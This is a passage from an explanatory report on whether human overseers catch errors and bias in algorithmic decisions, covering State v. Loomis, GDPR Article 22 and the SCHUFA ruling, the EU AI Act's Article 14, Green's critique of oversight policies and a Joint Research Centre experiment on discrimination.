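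This comparison does not show how doctors would do with the system's help. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial in which clinicians worked with a different AI. Seventy clinicians worked on diagnostic problems, most with a language model that compared its own assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Clinicians with ordinary resources scored 75%. Those with the AI scored 85% when it gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, and the AI alone scored 90%. The AI improved clinicians' scores considerably, but clinicians using it did not outscore the AI alone. The AI's lead over them was not statistically significant.

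AI therefore probably still improves people's performance in 2026, and the gain may be larger where the AI is much better. The average synergy of 0.46, found on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI alone, now applies to fewer tasks. But average accuracy can be the wrong standard. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, which a pooled accuracy score does not count separately.

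How people behave at work is also uncertain. Berger and colleagues classed all 370 of the earlier effect sizes as coming from artificial laboratory or online settings. About 85% came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Pooling cannot show how a judge who fears public blame will use a risk score if no experiment in the pool includes that pressure. The researchers also required a score for the person alone and for the AI alone, which excludes tasks that neither could do alone.

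An organisation therefore cannot assume that its own system matches the average. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro said that many organisations may be overestimating how well their systems work. To check, they would have to test the person, the AI and the two together on the same cases, and test again whenever the model changes.

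## Human oversight rules and the evidence on whether people catch errors

Many laws and court rulings on algorithms require a person to take part in the decision. Some instruct judges to treat a score with caution, some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that a person be able to understand and override the system. These rules can prevent errors only if the person notices that a prediction is wrong and overrides it, which people in the experiments often failed to do.

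### A written warning to judges

A Wisconsin judge who had seen Eric Loomis's high COMPAS risk scores sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not check the scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning to the judge that, among other things, the method is secret, nobody has validated the scores on Wisconsin's population, and some studies suggest they may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are. The court expected judges to use their discretion in applying the score to each defendant.

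A judge who reads the warning learns that the score may be too high for a black defendant, but not by how much. If she adjusts it, she may lower it too little and leave some of the bias in place, or too much and introduce a new error.

Requiring judges to give reasons other than the score also does not show that the score had no influence. In the trial with Anthropic's programming agent, the analysts rarely mentioned the agent in their written justifications, although it had strongly affected their choices. A judge could likewise give sound reasons for a sentence that she would not have chosen without the score.

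### Data protection law in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

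If "solely" meant that no person took part, a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score, and the lender then refused a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision can count as automated even when a person had the power to change it and knew about automation bias.

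The ruling makes reliance on a score a legal question, but the court did not say how to measure it. How often a lender agrees with the score is a poor measure. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 95% of applicants with low scores. The scores changed few decisions if staff would have refused 90% of those applicants without seeing the scores, but more than half if they would have refused only 40%. To find out which is true, the bank needs staff to make some decisions without seeing the score.

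In February 2025, the same court ruled on what companies must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the result, might be. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

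Counterfactual explanations did not make people more accurate in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, but those participants were judging strangers. An applicant who learns that an unpaid debt lowered her score may know that the debt is not hers, so an explanation that doesn't help a loan officer can still help her.

The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. But EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that by March 2026, a draft under discussion among the member states' governments appeared to drop that change.

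### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public services. Its *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output.

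Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. It does for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. Those for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation gives delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

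The duties will cover a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

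Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty on automation bias is weak and hard to enforce. A provider might try to satisfy it with a notice in the manual. Article 14 applies to the provider, but the organisation that uses the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and time pressure. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the provision requiring this does not mention automation bias. A breach is also hard to prove, because a single bad decision is not enough to show that a person relied on the system too much.

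Awareness may do little to stop people from following wrong predictions. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had trained in AI's limitations, yet planted errors still misled them. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that automation bias is the only bias the Act names. A provider that concentrates on preventing it may encourage people to reject good predictions.

### Green's case against oversight policies

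*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that the evidence suggests they cannot, and that the policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a biased score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official may take the blame for a tool that the agency chose and a company built.

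This argument holds even if people catch some errors, as long as they miss enough to make the agency's reassurance false. If a tool wrongly flags 100 families and caseworkers clear 40 of them, oversight has helped those 40, but the other 60 remain wrongly flagged by a tool the agency might not have adopted without the promise of oversight.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

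Under such a rule, Dane County would probably have had to wait for the results of its trial before using its risk assessment for all eligible defendants. But when a tool works, waiting delays its benefits. In Grimon and Mills's trial, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when social workers could see the risk scores. People also make errors and show bias when they decide without an algorithm, and nobody had to prove the quality of those decisions before they became normal practice. A fair test would compare decisions made by the tool and its overseers with the decisions they would replace.

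### Replies to Green, and what oversight is for

People catch some serious errors. Allegheny County's call screeners followed faulty risk scores less often than correct ones. Professionals may also know things that the algorithm does not. HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But people do not always use such knowledge well, and most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

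Another reply is that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Suppose a lender's algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, and 10 of its errors come from files that contain someone else's debts. If those 10 people appeal and an employee corrects their files, accuracy rises only from 90% to 91%. An experiment could easily miss an improvement that small, but the corrections decide whether those 10 people get a loan. The appeal also gives them someone who must listen to them and give reasons.

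Oversight can serve accuracy, fairness or responsibility, and each needs its own test. Researchers can test accuracy by comparing errors with and without the human reviewer. To test fairness, they need to compare how the final decisions treat different groups, because an accurate reviewer can still be biased. To test responsibility, they need to ask whether the affected person can learn the reasons for the decision, whether somebody has the power and time to change it, and who answers for a failure.

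Most of the evidence against human oversight concerns accuracy, so it does not show that people should lose the right to appeal. But having that right does not justify telling the public that officials will catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green's point about blame is also an objection to some oversight meant to make someone responsible for decisions, because an employee who has 30 seconds per case and needs a manager's permission to disagree is not really responsible for the decision.

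### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Germany and Italy act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

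The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used applicants' gender and nationality as well as their age, education, income and interview score, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how many sums their chosen applicant had done or how much the applicant had repaid. The researchers randomly gave 477 professionals the generic AI, 474 the fair AI and 460 no AI. Both AIs showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic the AI used. Professionals with the generic AI could see a man receive a high grade for being male. They also read that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

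*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the experiment, compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended:

| Average result | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid by applicants that bankers chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Repaid by applicants the AI recommended | 119.8 | 114.9 | n/a |
| Sums done by applicants that recruiters chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
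| Sums done by applicants the AI recommended | 64.8 | 61.2 | n/a |

Neither AI improved the professionals' choices, which were about as good as picking at random. The professionals would have done better by following the AI, but how much better is uncertain because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

The professionals showed little sign of automation bias. Even when the AI's overall grades differed most, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. This is limited evidence that people cannot recognise a discriminatory AI, because people who almost ignore both systems would follow them at similar rates even if they could tell which one discriminated.

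Professionals who used the generic AI rated it as no less fair than those who used the fair AI rated theirs, even though they were given a written description of it and could see its grades for gender and nationality. The experiment had no group that used the generic AI without the description, so it cannot show whether the description had any effect. But it gives little reason to expect that a warning like the one in *Loomis* is enough.

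### How the AI's bias combined with the overseers' own

Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans among otherwise similar applicants. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the generic AI turned this preference into discrimination against women, but the detailed analysis in the full report supports only the weaker claim that the preference shrank. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

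Before the task, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. These preferences predicted their choices about equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. An AI that ignores nationality therefore did not stop people from acting on their own views about it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when its grades matched those preferences. This resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for among Dutch officials, but a simpler explanation is that someone who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that grades men higher, even if she always gives its grades the same small weight. Preferences had equal influence with and without an AI, which fits this explanation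 well.

Whether the overseers "failed" depends on whether they are compared with people deciding alone or with a fully automated system. Suppose an AI recommends the man in all 100 pairs of a man and a woman. People alone would choose 45 men, and people who see the recommendations choose 52. The AI has made their decisions less favourable to women, but a fully automated system would have chosen 100 men. In this example, the overseers block most of the AI's discrimination mainly by ignoring its recommendations, so they also lose whatever accuracy it could have added.

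The professionals also were not told to prevent discrimination, and only performance affected their pay. A person whose job is to check for bias might behave differently. In interviews with 13 of them, however, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well.

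The EU Policy Lab, the team within the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions as well as testing the AI. The experiment supports this, because testing the fair AI alone would not have revealed the nationality bias that people added afterwards. More studies like it would help, since few have compared the fairness of hiring decisions by people, by AI and by the two together (Kaya and Bogers, 2026).

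Monitoring also has to cover many decisions at once, because an overseer who sees one applicant at a time cannot detect a gap between groups. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a case in which a company invites 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below a common warning level of 80%, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The same rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women would be very hard to explain by chance.

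### Designs that might make oversight work

An organisation can require staff to record their own answer before they see the prediction. Like other kinds of cognitive forcing, this can make people reject right predictions as well as wrong ones, as the veterinary radiologists did, so it suits work in which accepting a wrong prediction does more harm than rejecting a right one. The record also helps in assigning responsibility, because reviewers can see how often staff changed their answer after seeing the prediction. A lender could use it to answer the question in the SCHUFA ruling of whether the lender drew strongly on the score. The record would be less useful if staff entered a careless first answer because they knew the prediction was coming.

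The best evidence for explanations that people can check comes from the maze experiments and Irons and colleagues' fact-checking study. An explanation can't confirm a prediction about the future, but it can help people check the inputs. For example, a loan officer or an applicant can confirm that a missed payment happened. For a risk score, a list of the recorded facts with their sources is probably more useful than a chart of how much each fact affected the score.

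**Outcome feedback.** Berger and colleagues' pooled results on feedback are promising but uncertain, and feedback on single outcomes misled Green and Chen's participants. Feedback that combines many outcomes should mislead people less. For example, an employer could tell a manager that 30 of the 50 people she hired against the test's advice left within a year, compared with 15 of 50 similar hires whom the test recommended. This still needs testing, and it leaves out applicants who weren't hired. It also wouldn't improve fairness unless the employer broke down the results by demographic group.

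The main evidence for sending each case to either the person or the AI is a policy for X-rays that Agarwal and colleagues calculated but did not test in a trial. Outside medicine, dividing cases this way also raises a legal problem. If an AI refuses a loan by itself, the decision is solely automated, and the lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. To avoid this, the lender could let the AI approve loans and send every possible refusal to an employee without showing the score, but she would soon realise that the AI would have refused everyone she saw. Mixing in some applicants whom the AI would approve would hide its prediction better, but would take more staff time.

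An organisation can test its staff by inserting cases with wrong predictions and counting how many they catch. Airports already test baggage screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In medical work, experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues show that planted errors can reveal weaknesses that experience and training do not remove, but not that regular testing makes people better at catching errors.

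A test that plants errors to see whether staff catch them needs enough cases. If an employee catches 5 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. If a department catches 50 of 100, the range is about 40% to 60%. The test must also include correct predictions, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. To test fairness, an employer can give different staff the same application with only the name or nationality changed. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because frequent errors may make people more careful than usual. Nobody should act on a planted case as if it were real.

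While the AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine published an article that called for mandatory tests of human oversight. The article opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018. The car's human driver had the formal power to intervene, but the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, which was too late to act.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system, given the cost. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps with a checklist of known causes of the bias and remedies for it. A checklist would cost less than testing but could not show whether the staff in a particular office catch errors. Regulators could require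 a test where a missed error would have severe consequences and the organisation relies on human review to justify using the system.
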